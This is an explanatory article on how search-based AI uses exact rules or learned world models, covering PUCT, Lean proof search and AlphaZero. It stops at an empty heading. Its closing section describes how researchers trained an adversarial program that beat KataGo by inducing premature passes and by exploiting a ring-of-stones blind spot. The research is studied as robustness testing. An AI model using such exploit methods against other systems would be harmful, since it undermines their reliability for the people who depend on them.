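# Exact rules and learned world models in search-based AI: what the difference means for safety

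## What a transition model is and how a search uses one

Many AI systems choose their actions by looking ahead, which researchers call search or planning. Before a chess program moves, it generates the positions that each legal move could lead to, then the positions that could follow those, and it estimates how good each one is. The same procedure can find a mathematical proof, steer a robot arm or play a video game. Every version depends on a transition model, a component that takes a situation and a possible action and returns the next situation.

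For chess, Go or formal logic, people have written the rules down, and a program that applies them correctly always computes the correct result of a move. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, searches with exact rules. Nobody has a complete set of rules for a kitchen or a busy street, so engineers fit a world model to data instead, and this learned model is an approximation. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which learns its own model even for games whose rules people know.

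Looking ahead can help with safety because a system can try an action in a model before taking it in the world. Plaat, Kosters and Preuss (2020), in *Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey*, point out that a planner can take back a step inside a transition model, whereas an agent cannot undo an action in its environment. A robot can drop a glass a thousand times in its model without breaking a real one. But the search examines only the model, so a plan that works there may fail in the world if the model is wrong. A forced win under the rules of chess is also a forced win on the board, but a robot may find a chair in a path that is clear in its model.

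### States, actions and rewards

A *state* describes the situation at one moment. In chess, it is the position on the board and whose turn it is. An *action* is one of the choices open in that state, such as a legal move. The *transition function* takes a state and an action and returns the next state or, if chance is involved, a probability for each possible next state. A *reward* is a number the system receives at each step. In chess it is usually 0 until the game ends, then +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Some problems need only a *goal test*, a yes-or-no check of whether a state is the desired one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a goal test is a special case of a reward, in which the system receives 1 if it has reached the goal state and 0 otherwise.

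The standard way to combine these parts is the *Markov decision process*. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) defines it as a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $P_a(s, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R_a(s, s')$ is the reward for that step. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which slightly favors reaching it sooner. Chess and Go use $\gamma = 1$, and each move leads to one particular position with probability 1.

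The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Plaat notes that chess as people play it breaks this assumption, because the fifty-move rule depends on earlier moves. The usual fix is to include the history in the state. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero the last 100 board positions in chess so that it could predict draws correctly. So even when the rules are exact, someone has to decide what goes into the state. A program that had every piece movement right but kept no count of moves would still be wrong about some draws.

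Two further terms describe behaviour in such a process. A *policy* assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The *value* of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the total discounted reward to expect from there on. For a policy that picks one action per state, values in neighbouring states obey the Bellman equation:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s, \pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

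The value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow. The transition function supplies the weights in that average. For noughts and crosses, a computer can calculate every value exactly by working backwards from the finished games. This is not feasible for larger games. If every position had thirty legal moves, looking six moves ahead would mean considering 729 million sequences.

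### Tree search, one simulation at a time

*Tree search* uses a limited amount of computation on the sequences of actions that seem most worth examining. The current state is the root of the tree, each branch is an action, and each node is the state that the actions above it lead to. In the Monte Carlo tree search that AlphaZero and MuZero use, the tree grows through repeated *simulations*. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) defines a simulation as going from the root down to a leaf, then updating the estimates on the way back.

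Two estimates from trained neural networks guide the search. The *policy prior* estimates which actions are worth trying in a state, and the *value function* estimates how well things will turn out from that state. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, the prior controls the breadth of the tree by concentrating the search on a few promising moves, and the value function controls the depth by estimating the outcome without playing the game to its end.

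A simulation begins with *selection*. Starting at the root, the search picks an action using a formula that weighs past results against the prior, moves to the state below, and repeats this until it reaches an action it has not yet tried. In *expansion*, the transition model computes the state that action leads to, and the search adds this state to the tree as a new node. In *evaluation*, the networks take the new state and return a value for it and priors for the actions available there. *Backup* then carries the value up the path to the root, adding one to the visit count and updating the running average at each step. If a move has averaged 0.5 over ten visits and the eleventh returns 0.94, the new average is (10 × 0.5 + 0.94) / 11, or 0.54. In a two-player game, the search chooses moves for both sides, and a result that is good for one player counts against the other.

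After a fixed number of simulations (800 per move for MuZero's board games), the program can play the move at the root with the most visits. The visit count is more reliable than the average evaluation, because a move visited only twice can have a high average by chance.

### The PUCT rule, worked by hand

The formula for selection in AlphaZero goes by the name PUCT. From a state $s$ the search takes the action $a$ with the highest score:

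$$\text{score}(a) = Q(s,a) + c \cdot P(s,a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value the search has found for the action so far. $P(s,a)$ is the prior, not the transition probability, which the literature also writes as $P$. $N(s,a)$ counts the visits to the action, $N(s)$ is the sum of those counts over all actions in the state, and the constant $c$ sets how strongly the search favours exploration.

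Take $c = 1.25$ and three moves that have had 10, 5 and 1 visits. The total is 16, and its square root is 4.

| Move | Average value | Prior | Visits | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 | 1.25 × 0.2 × 4 / 11 = 0.09 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.25 × 0.5 × 4 / 6 = 0.42 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.25 × 0.3 × 4 / 2 = 0.75 | 0.85 |

The search tries move C, although its average is by far the lowest, because C has been visited only once and the network rated it fairly promising. If the new visit again returns 0.1, C's bonus falls to about 0.52 and its score to 0.62, so the next simulation tries B, whose score is now 0.83. If the visit returns 0.9 instead, C's average rises to 0.5 and its score to about 1.02, so the next simulation tries C again.

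A low prior can also keep the search from trying a move. An older rule, UCT, has no prior in its exploration bonus and tries every action once before applying its formula. PUCT does not try every action first. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) describes PUCT's exploration bonus as a heuristic departure from UCB1, the better-founded rule behind UCT. PUCT's bonus scales with the square root of the total visit count, while UCB1 uses the square root of that count's logarithm. If the network had given move C a prior of 0.01 and the search had never visited it, its bonus would be about 0.05, and the search would ignore it for a long time. The rules of chess would predict the result of that move perfectly, but they make no difference unless the search tries it.

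MuZero's version of the formula replaces the constant with 1.25 plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the visit count. That term is below 0.001 at 16 visits and about 0.04 at 800, so the hand calculation would give the same result.

A search uses its transition model when it expands the tree with a new node. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that MuZero's search calls its dynamics function, the learned counterpart of the rules, at most once per simulation. The search stores the resulting state and reward, and later simulations that follow the same path reuse them. The networks that evaluate a new node receive only the state that the model produced, so a wrong prediction stays in the tree for the rest of that search, and everything below it starts from a state that would not have occurred. AlphaZero's search also uses the rules of the game to list the legal moves at each node and to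 detect the end of the game, when it replaces the network's estimate with the true result.

### Four distinctions

Discussions of planning often combine four separate properties of a transition model into a single contrast between "known rules" and "learned model". A model can have some of these properties without the others.

Transition models differ in origin, since people supply them or a system learns them from data, and in accuracy, since they match the environment exactly or only approximately. A supplied model can be approximate, and a learned one can be exact. Plaat and colleagues describe models that come with the problem as perfect and learned ones as containing errors and biases, which does no harm for board games but does not always hold elsewhere. For example, an engineer can write a physics simulator for a robot arm by hand and get the friction wrong. The early planning method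 Dyna, in the simple form that *Reinforcement Learning* sets out, learns a model by storing each observed result in a table. If the environment is deterministic, every entry the agent has filled in is exact. The table cannot predict results the agent has not observed, whereas a neural network predicts those by generalising.

Whether a transition model includes chance is separate from whether it is exact. The rules of backgammon are exact even though the outcome of a turn is random, because they give the correct probability of each dice roll. MuZero's original model is approximate even though it returns a single next state for each action.

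*Model scope*, the set of things that a model can represent, is easy to overlook. The rules of chess are exact but extremely narrow. They don't represent an opponent's fatigue or the computer's power supply, so a search over them cannot find a plan that involves either. A learned model may cover much more, but cover it badly. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a model with limited capacity that learns from images. The model may use that capacity to predict the background, which fills most of the picture, and neglect the small moving objects that matter for control. Some designers deliberately narrow the scope by training a partial world model, which predicts only selected features of what the system observes.

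The table places five cases along these lines. Lean, in the second row, is a proof assistant, a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checking them.

| Case | Origin of the model | Accuracy | Chance | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Given: the rules of the game | Exact | None | One board |
| Proof search in Lean | Given: the rules of a formal logic | Exact, software bugs aside | None | Formal statements |
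| Atari game, as MuZero plays it | Learned from screen images, actions and scores | Approximate | None in the model | What helps to predict scores and good moves in one game |
| Robot | Learned from sensor data, often on top of given physics | Approximate | Usually some | Whatever the sensors and the designers capture |
| Weather forecast | Given equations, patterns learned from past weather, or both | Approximate | Forecasters compare many runs | The atmosphere, with few human decisions in it |

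The Atari game is a computer program with exact rules, and a designer with access to it could search with those rules directly. Its entry is "approximate" because MuZero searches without them. Accuracy and origin describe the model that a system searches with, and the same environment can have several such models. The weather forecast is also a transition model, but nothing searches over it because it normally has no actions to choose between.

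### Logical and empirical uncertainty

A chess program and a robot can both be unsure what to do, for different reasons. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer whose program an observer knows in full. The observer may still not know what it will output. The input may depend on a coin toss that the observer did not see. This is *empirical uncertainty*, which can be resolved only by looking at the coin. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which the observer has not worked out. This is *logical uncertainty*, and calculation alone can resolve it because the answer follows from what the observer already knows.

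In a transition model, empirical uncertainty is about which rules the environment follows, and logical uncertainty is about what follows from rules already known. A chess program knows all the rules but not the best move, so its uncertainty about the position is logical. A robot also faces empirical uncertainty, because it has an incomplete account of how its gripper, the floor and the people nearby will behave. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that even an agent that knew the true physics and the initial conditions might be able to work out their consequences only very roughly.

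Ordinary probability theory handles empirical uncertainty well but does not allow for logical uncertainty. If one statement implies another, the laws of probability require the second to be at least as probable as the first. Any true statement of arithmetic follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner would have to be as certain of the 87,653rd digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this problem back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. They give an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to unproved statements and improves them over time, but they consider it impractical.

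Game programs use something cruder, the value function. A network may rate a chess position at 0.3 on a scale from −1 to +1, although under perfect play the position is a win, a draw or a loss. The 0.3 summarises how similar positions turned out in games between imperfect players, and it stands in for a calculation that would take too long to finish. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls it a fallacy to treat the output of a deterministic computation as a random event. The distinction matters in practice because further search can improve on the 0.3, which would be impossible if the 0.3 reflected a coin toss still to come rather than an unfinished calculation.

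As Garrabrant and colleagues remark, most practical situations mix the two kinds of uncertainty. A robot that searches over a learned world model is uncertain about exactly what the model implies and about whether the model is right. More simulations reduce only the first uncertainty. They can establish beyond doubt that a plan succeeds in the model, but the plan can still fail if the model leaves out a chair in the robot's path.

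## Proof search: the rules of logic as the transition model

Finding a proof in Lean is a search problem much like finding a good move in chess. The state is the list of open *goals*, the statements that still need a proof, each with the hypotheses available for proving it. An action is a *tactic*, a command that turns the current goal into zero or more new goals. A tactic might rewrite part of an equation, apply a known theorem or split the goal into cases. Lean runs the tactic and returns the new list of goals, or an error if the tactic does not apply, so Lean is the transition model. The search succeeds when no goals remain and the *kernel*, the small part of Lean that checks finished proofs, accepts the proof.

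*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that tactics are small programs that build a *proof term*, a data structure containing the entire argument from the axioms to the conclusion. The kernel checks this term, not the tactics that built it. If a tactic has a bug and builds a faulty term, the kernel rejects it, so an accepted proof can mislead only if the kernel has a bug or the formal statement fails to express the intended problem.

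The rules of chess also supply a list of legal moves. Lean has no such list, because a tactic is a piece of text and one could try an unlimited number of texts. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, a 2022 paper by Lample, Lachaux and colleagues at Meta, names this as a main difference from board games. A prover has to sample candidate tactics from a language model, and if they all fail, it has no information about where to sample next.

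### A proof by induction

The sum of the first $n$ odd numbers is $n^2$. For example, when $n = 4$, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. We can prove this for every $n$ by induction, showing that the statement holds for 0 and that if it holds for a number $k$, it also holds for $k + 1$. Four tactics are enough to write this proof in Lean.

| Tactic | Effect | Goals that remain |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | The first $n$ odd numbers sum to $n^2$ |
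| `induction n` | Splits the goal in two | Base case: the sum of no numbers is $0^2$. Step: if the first $k$ odd numbers sum to $k^2$, the first $k+1$ sum to $(k+1)^2$ |
| `simp` | Simplifies the base case to 0 = 0 and closes it | The step |
| `rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]` | Separates the last odd number, $2k+1$, and replaces the rest of the sum with $k^2$ | $k^2 + (2k+1) = (k+1)^2$ |
| `ring` | Checks the algebra | None |

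The label `ih` stands for the induction hypothesis, the assumption that the statement holds for $k$. The long name beside it belongs to a theorem in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

Both goals need a proof, because either one alone can hold for a false statement. Suppose someone claims that the first $n$ odd numbers sum to $n^2 + 1$. The inductive step holds, since $k^2 + 1 + (2k+1) = (k+1)^2 + 1$, but the base case fails because the sum of no numbers is 0, not 1. If the claimed sum is $n^3$ instead, the base case holds but the inductive step fails at $k = 1$, where $1 + 3$ is 4, not 8.

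### Searching when a goal splits

A proof search has to handle two kinds of branching. When several tactics could apply to a goal, the search needs only one that works, but when a tactic splits a goal into parts, the search has to prove all of them.

HyperTree Proof Search represents this with a *hypergraph*, in which one edge can lead from a goal to a set of goals. Each simulation follows all the subgoals of a chosen tactic at once instead of a single path, so any simulation can complete a proof. A learned *critic* estimates the probability that the prover can solve each goal, and the value of a goal is the product of the values of its subgoals. If the critic gives the base case 0.9 and the step 0.4, the induction tactic is worth 0.36. To use the product, Lample and colleagues assume for simplicity that success on one subgoal is independent of success on another. The product is also useful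 because if every tactic the prover tries on a subgoal fails, that subgoal gets the value 0, and so does the whole split, however easy the other part is.

AlphaProof, Hubert and colleagues' prover at Google DeepMind, places an *AND node* at each split. It estimates the number of tactics still needed instead of a probability, and gives the node the worst value among its subgoals. In the example, the base case needs one more tactic and the step needs two, so their values are −1 and −2, and the node's value is −2. The starting goal has the value −3, although the finished proof contains four tactics, because only the longest branch counts. Hubert and colleagues chose this over adding up all the tactics because it encourages the prover to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty. At an AND node, the search favours the unproven subgoal that looks hardest, to avoid spending much effort on an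 easy part when the other part may be impossible.

### How AlphaProof searches and learns

AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion parameters. It takes the current goals as text and returns six candidate tactics and a value estimate. Each tactic has a reward of −1, so the value is the negative of the number of tactics expected to be needed for the longest remaining branch.

The search adapts AlphaZero's and has three phases: selection, expansion (which includes the network's evaluation of the new state) and backpropagation. Selection uses a version of the PUCT rule. The search gives each goal a score between 0 and 1, starting at 1 for a goal one step from completion and multiplying by 0.99 for each further step, so a goal ten steps away scores 0.91 and one thirty steps away scores 0.75. A tactic that the search has not yet followed starts 32 steps worse than the network's estimate for the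 goal it applies to. When the search expands a new state, it runs the candidate tactics in Lean, throws away those that fail, and merges those that lead to the same result.

In the settings listed in Hubert and colleagues' supplementary tables, the search raises each prior to the power 1/200, which turns priors of 0.5 and 0.01 into 0.997 and 0.977 and so nearly erases the difference. The network's probabilities therefore matter mainly in determining which tactics it samples. It samples six tactics for each state, and the search requests six more only after visiting that state about 2,150 times. Few states can be visited that often in a search of 4,000 simulations, which Hubert and colleagues used for several of their evaluations. If the right tactic is missing from the first six, the search will usually have to find another route.

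The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 pairs of states and tactics from human proofs in Mathlib. The reinforcement learning that followed needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. A version of Google's Gemini language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, often translating the same problem in several ways. Even a mistranslated statement was usable, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove it.

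AlphaProof tried to prove a statement in half of its attempts and to disprove it in the other half. A new statement got 250 simulations, and the allowance grew by 17% for each recent failure, up to 16,000. The network learned only from completed proofs and disproofs, not from searches that ran out of time, since those statements might still be true. This stage used about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), and translating the problems had taken about 100,000.

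For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps learning after it receives the problem, a method called *test-time reinforcement learning*. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on these variants and the original. Lean checks every proof, so the copy gets correct feedback even on problems nobody has posed before.

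The table gives the share of problems solved at four levels of computation. The first four columns of results cover 258 past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and the last covers 189 problems from the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates.

| Computation per problem | All IMO | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
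| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 39.4% |
| Test-time learning, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 45.5% |
| Test-time learning, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses 360,000 times as much computation as the first. The extra computation raised the score by about 28 percentage points in algebra and about nine in combinatorics. Lean's rules are as exact for combinatorics as for algebra, so something else must explain the gap, such as the length of the proofs, how these problems are expressed in Lean, or the quality of the network's guesses.

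In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems at that year's IMO, all but the two combinatorics problems. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. The total of 28 points out of 42 was in the silver-medal range, one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, far longer than contestants get.

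### From single tactics to whole proofs

Most leading provers since then do not search one tactic at a time. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trace the change in *Numina-Lean-Agent*. Early neural provers predicted single tactics and searched over them. Later models wrote whole proofs at once, partly because searching was inefficient. The newest systems are *agents*, language models that write Lean code, compile it, read the errors and revise the code.

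Harmonic's Aristotle still searches step by step. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a proof-search model with Monte Carlo tree search and a separate component for informal reasoning, and reports that it reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO. Seed-Prover 1.5 is instead an agent, with a model trained to call Lean and other tools while it works. Axiom Math's AxiomProver uses several agents. Numina-Lean-Agent adds Lean tools, theorem search and an informal prover to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent.

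The strongest recent results come from *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a deliberately simple loop. A language model edits a Lean file, and Lean returns errors and open goals after every edit. When the model submits the file, a separate program checks that it proves the original statement without unfinished steps or added assumptions. If the check fails, a language model summarises the progress and the work continues. *h1* has no prescribed search tree or plan for dividing up the proof.

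AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's successor to AlphaProof, has a version in each style. The basic one is a loop like h1. The full version evolves proof outlines, uses language models to rate them, and runs several provers in parallel, with AlphaProof among its components. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built from general language models that also keeps an explicit search structure. The system stores goals in a graph of alternatives and required parts, much like the AND nodes above, but its steps are whole proofs and outlines instead of single tactics. It can also reuse a result proved on one branch in another.

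| System | How it works with Lean | Putnam 2025, out of 12 | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Tree search over tactics | | Silver-medal level at IMO 2024, with AlphaGeometry 2 |
| Aristotle | Tree search over tactics, guided by informal reasoning | 10 | Gold-medal level at IMO 2025 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Writes proofs and calls Lean as a tool | 11 | |
| AxiomProver | Several cooperating agents | 12 | All 6 problems of IMO 2026 |
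| Numina-Lean-Agent | Coding agent that writes and revises proofs | 12 | Helped to formalise the Brascamp–Lieb theorem |
| LEAP | Writes proofs and outlines, stores subgoals in a graph | 12 | 70% of 60 olympiad-style problems, against 48% for Aristotle |
| AlphaProof Nexus | Loop, with evolved outlines and AlphaProof in the full version | | Nine problems posed by Paul Erdős |
| h1 | Loop of editing, compiling and revising | 12 | 670 of 672 past Putnam problems, all 6 of IMO 2026, eight open problems |

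These scores were obtained under different conditions. When Kung and colleagues ran Aristotle twice themselves, it solved nine of the Putnam problems instead of ten. The Numina team allowed about $50 for most problems but $1,000 for the hardest one, which also needed a special procedure for splitting the proof. Moalla and colleagues object to the usual practice of comparing numbers of attempts, because one system can use many times more computation per attempt than another.

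The comparison between writing proofs with and without Lean's feedback is clearer. Kung and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 128 attempts at each of the Putnam 2025 problems, with no chance to revise, and it solved none. The same model solved all twelve in LEAP, and Moalla and colleagues report that it also did so in h1, at about $7 per problem. Part of the gain must come from the extra computation used for repeated revisions. But a language model that writes a whole proof without compiling it has to predict how Lean will respond to each line, and these learned predictions can be wrong. Compiling the file replaces them with Lean's actual response.

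How often the proof is compiled seems to matter too. AxProverBase, an earlier loop, rewrites the complete proof after each round of feedback, whereas h1 makes small edits and compiles after each one. With the same model and a limit of $20 per problem, AxProverBase solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems and h1 solved 69. Some of this difference comes from h1's tools for searching the library, testing fragments and inspecting definitions. When Moalla and colleagues removed them, h1's score fell to 49.

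It is less clear whether an explicit search structure still helps. Kung and colleagues found that their graph did better than a plain tree. Moalla and colleagues compared simple loops with more elaborate systems on 707 problems. At least with a comparable model, they found only two problems that the elaborate system solved and their simple loop could not. They acknowledge that the language models may have seen some benchmark problems in training, which could make the systems look more alike than they are. A good prover now seems able to work without a tree, but all of these systems depend on Lean to check their work.

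### What exact rules give the search

A wrong guess in proof search wastes only computation. AlphaProof keeps one tree for the entire attempt and can save any state and return to it later, so it never has to commit to a step, whereas a chess program has to play a move before it sees the reply. Some of h1's successful attempts went through as many as 1,123 rounds of summarising and restarting, or 95 hours of work, and the abandoned ideas did not harm the finished proofs. The computation can still be expensive, and a single Putnam problem cost about $82 with h1.

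Several problems at the 2024 olympiad required contestants to find an answer and then prove it. Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each of these problems, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest. AlphaProof could waste time trying to prove the wrong answers that remained, but it could not end up with a false solution, because a false statement has no valid proof.

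Lean also applies the same rules to an open research problem as to a school exercise. A neural network's guesses may get worse far from its training data, but a bad guess can only make the search fail and cannot produce a false theorem. The eight open problems that h1 settled include the existence of a particular quantum state and a variant of Erdős problem 138, which concerns patterns that must appear when whole numbers are coloured with two colours. Test-time reinforcement learning also depends on the rules staying the same on unfamiliar problems. AlphaProof can train on hundreds of thousands of newly invented problems because Lean checks every attempt correctly. If a learned model checked them instead, it would be most likely to make mistakes on those new problems, and AlphaProof would learn from the mistakes. All this applies to formal statements, and whether a proof search could aim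 at anything beyond mathematics is a separate question.

Finally, the sequence of tactics that works during the search is itself the proof. A robot still has to carry out its plan, and a chess program still has to play its winning line, but a proof has no later stage that could go differently from the plan. AlphaProof does run a last independent check, in which the standard version of Lean processes the original statement and the complete proof together. With the same versions of Lean and its library, this check repeats the same deductions from the same starting point.

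Erdős problem 728 is an example. It asks how far $a + b$ can exceed $n$ if $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$, under conditions that rule out trivial cases. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) recounts how Kevin Barreto used Aristotle together with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to produce a proof in Lean. The formal proof was already complete when Sothanaphan translated it into ordinary mathematics so that more people could read it.

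### Which step is promising remains a guess

Lean can check that a step is valid, but not that it is useful. In the odd-number example, a prover could rewrite $n^2$ as $n^2 + 0$, then as $n^2 + 0 + 0$, and so on forever without an error. Kung and colleagues found a more serious form of this problem in LEAP, where a proof outline could compile while relying on intermediate results that were no easier to prove than the original theorem. They added a language model to review each outline and reject the unpromising ones, and how well it does this depends on what it has learned.

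A completed result can also be correct without being the best available, because Lean checks only whether the proof is valid. Sothanaphan notes that the mathematician Terence Tao saw how the argument for problem 728 could prove a considerably stronger statement.

Even with exact rules, it is often unclear why a search failed. The statement may be false, or it may have a proof that the search did not reach. AlphaProof limits how long each tactic may run and how large the numbers it uses may be, so it can discard a tactic that would have succeeded with more resources. All sixteen of h1's attempts at Erdős problem 125 ended because Lean ran out of time, although the full version of AlphaProof Nexus had found a proof.

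Better guesses let AlphaProof solve more problems with less search. Hubert and colleagues tested successive versions of the network from training on past olympiad problems, using the same kind of search. The final version solved about 30% of them with only 300 simulations. Earlier versions never reached that rate, even with vastly more search.

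## AlphaZero: exact rules combined with learned evaluation

A prover can keep searching until it has a complete proof, but a Go program has to move long before it has followed every line to the end of the game, so it relies on an estimate of who is winning. AlphaZero takes its transition model from the rules of the game but learns this estimate from experience, so the estimate can be wrong even though the transition model is exact.

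### Learning from its own games

AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo learned partly from 30 million positions in games between human experts, and in March 2016 it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), AlphaGo Zero needed none of this human data a year later. AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and shogi.

The program starts with a random network and plays against itself. It runs a tree search before every move, and when the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Each position from the game then becomes a training example with two targets: the share of visits that the search gave to each move, and the final result. Training adjusts the network to reduce the error

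$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game, $v$ is the network's value for the position, $\pi(a)$ is the share of visits that move $a$ received, and $p(a)$ is the network's prior for that move. The last term keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small.

Suppose the search gave a move 600 of its 800 visits, and the network's prior for it was 0.3. The target is 600/800, or 0.75, so training raises the prior. If the network's value for the position was 0.3 and the player to move went on to lose, the first term of the loss function is (−1 − 0.3)², or 1.69, and training lowers the value. The improved network then guides the next games, whose searches produce better targets. MuZero uses the same loop. Schrittwieser and colleagues updated the network that played the games every 1,000 training steps and trained on the most recent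 million board games.

### Three uses of the rules

In an appendix, Schrittwieser and colleagues list three ways AlphaZero's search relies on the given rules. First, the search uses the rules to compute the position that follows each move. In Go this includes removing captured stones, so one move can change a large part of the board. Second, it uses them to determine which moves are legal at each node, and discards the network's priors for all others. Third, it uses them to identify and score finished games.

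AlphaZero learns its move priors and its values for unfinished positions. The rules also determine the training result $z$, but $z$ is only a record of who won a game between two copies of the same imperfect player. A lost position can therefore be labelled a win if the opponent misses the winning reply.

The third use rarely helps until a game is nearly over. A Go player has roughly 250 possible moves per turn, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) gives AlphaZero's speed in Go as 16,000 positions per second. At that speed, examining every possible sequence would take about four seconds for two moves, 16 minutes for three and almost two years for five, and a game can last more than 200 moves. AlphaZero searches much further ahead along the few lines its network rates highly, but nearly all of these lines stop at an unfinished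 position, where the network has to estimate who is winning. That position could arise in a real game, but the network's estimate can still be wrong.

Self-play doesn't reliably remove such errors. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes an objectively lost chess position that the network rated at 0.004, about even, while search rated it at −0.82. The usual search did not visit the position, so it dropped out of the self-play games and the network couldn't learn from it. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares AlphaZero-style programs with exact solutions of simpler games, including Chomp, in which players take turns biting pieces off a chocolate bar with one poisoned square. Such a program can get excellent results from the usual starting position and still miss the best move in other positions. An additional training signal brought its play much closer to the exact solution. Since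 the rules were exact, the weakness was probably in what the network had learned.

### Training a program to beat KataGo

KataGo is a strong open-source Go program that David Wu modeled on AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary learned much as AlphaZero does, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo and trained only on its own turns. In the adversary's search tree, KataGo's network supplied KataGo's moves. The researchers could run this network on any position but did not use its parameters in the attack. The adversary started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

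The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played from its network alone, without search. Its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, an area does not count for a player while enemy stones remain in it, even stones that human players would agree to remove as hopeless. KataGo passed with such stones still on the board, and the adversary then passed too and won on points. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted a win by about 135 points on average, one move before KataGo lost by 86.

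A little search was enough to stop this. The adversary's win rate fell from 100% to 15% when KataGo used eight visits per move (roughly eight simulations), and at 32 visits the adversary could no longer exploit it. Search probably helped because two passes end the game, so even a shallow search reaches a finished position, where the exact score replaces the network's mistaken estimate.

The researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early and trained a new adversary, which exploited a weakness that search did not remove. The adversary won 97% of its games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, although Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits. Training the adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

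The adversary was a weak Go player. It ranked around novice level on a public server and lost to one of the researchers, an amateur. Another researcher, an expert player, learned the method from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on that server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a professional almost certain to win.

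### The ring of stones

In Go, the players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent removes the whole group from the board by filling the last empty point next to it. A surrounded group usually needs two separate empty spaces inside it to survive, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

The adversary first builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting it to another group, but it plays elsewhere until the ring can no longer be saved and the adversary can capture all of it.

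In a game that Wang and colleagues analysed in detail, the encirclement began at move 74. Just before move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might find. In such games, KataGo's network usually estimates KataGo's chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

The ring shape seems to cause the error. The researchers took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone so that the ring no longer closed. This altered the score by at most one point and left the best moves the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. KataGo implements the capture rule correctly and would remove the ring if the adversary filled the last empty point next to it. The error occurs several moves earlier, when the network has to estimate whether the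 ring will survive.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

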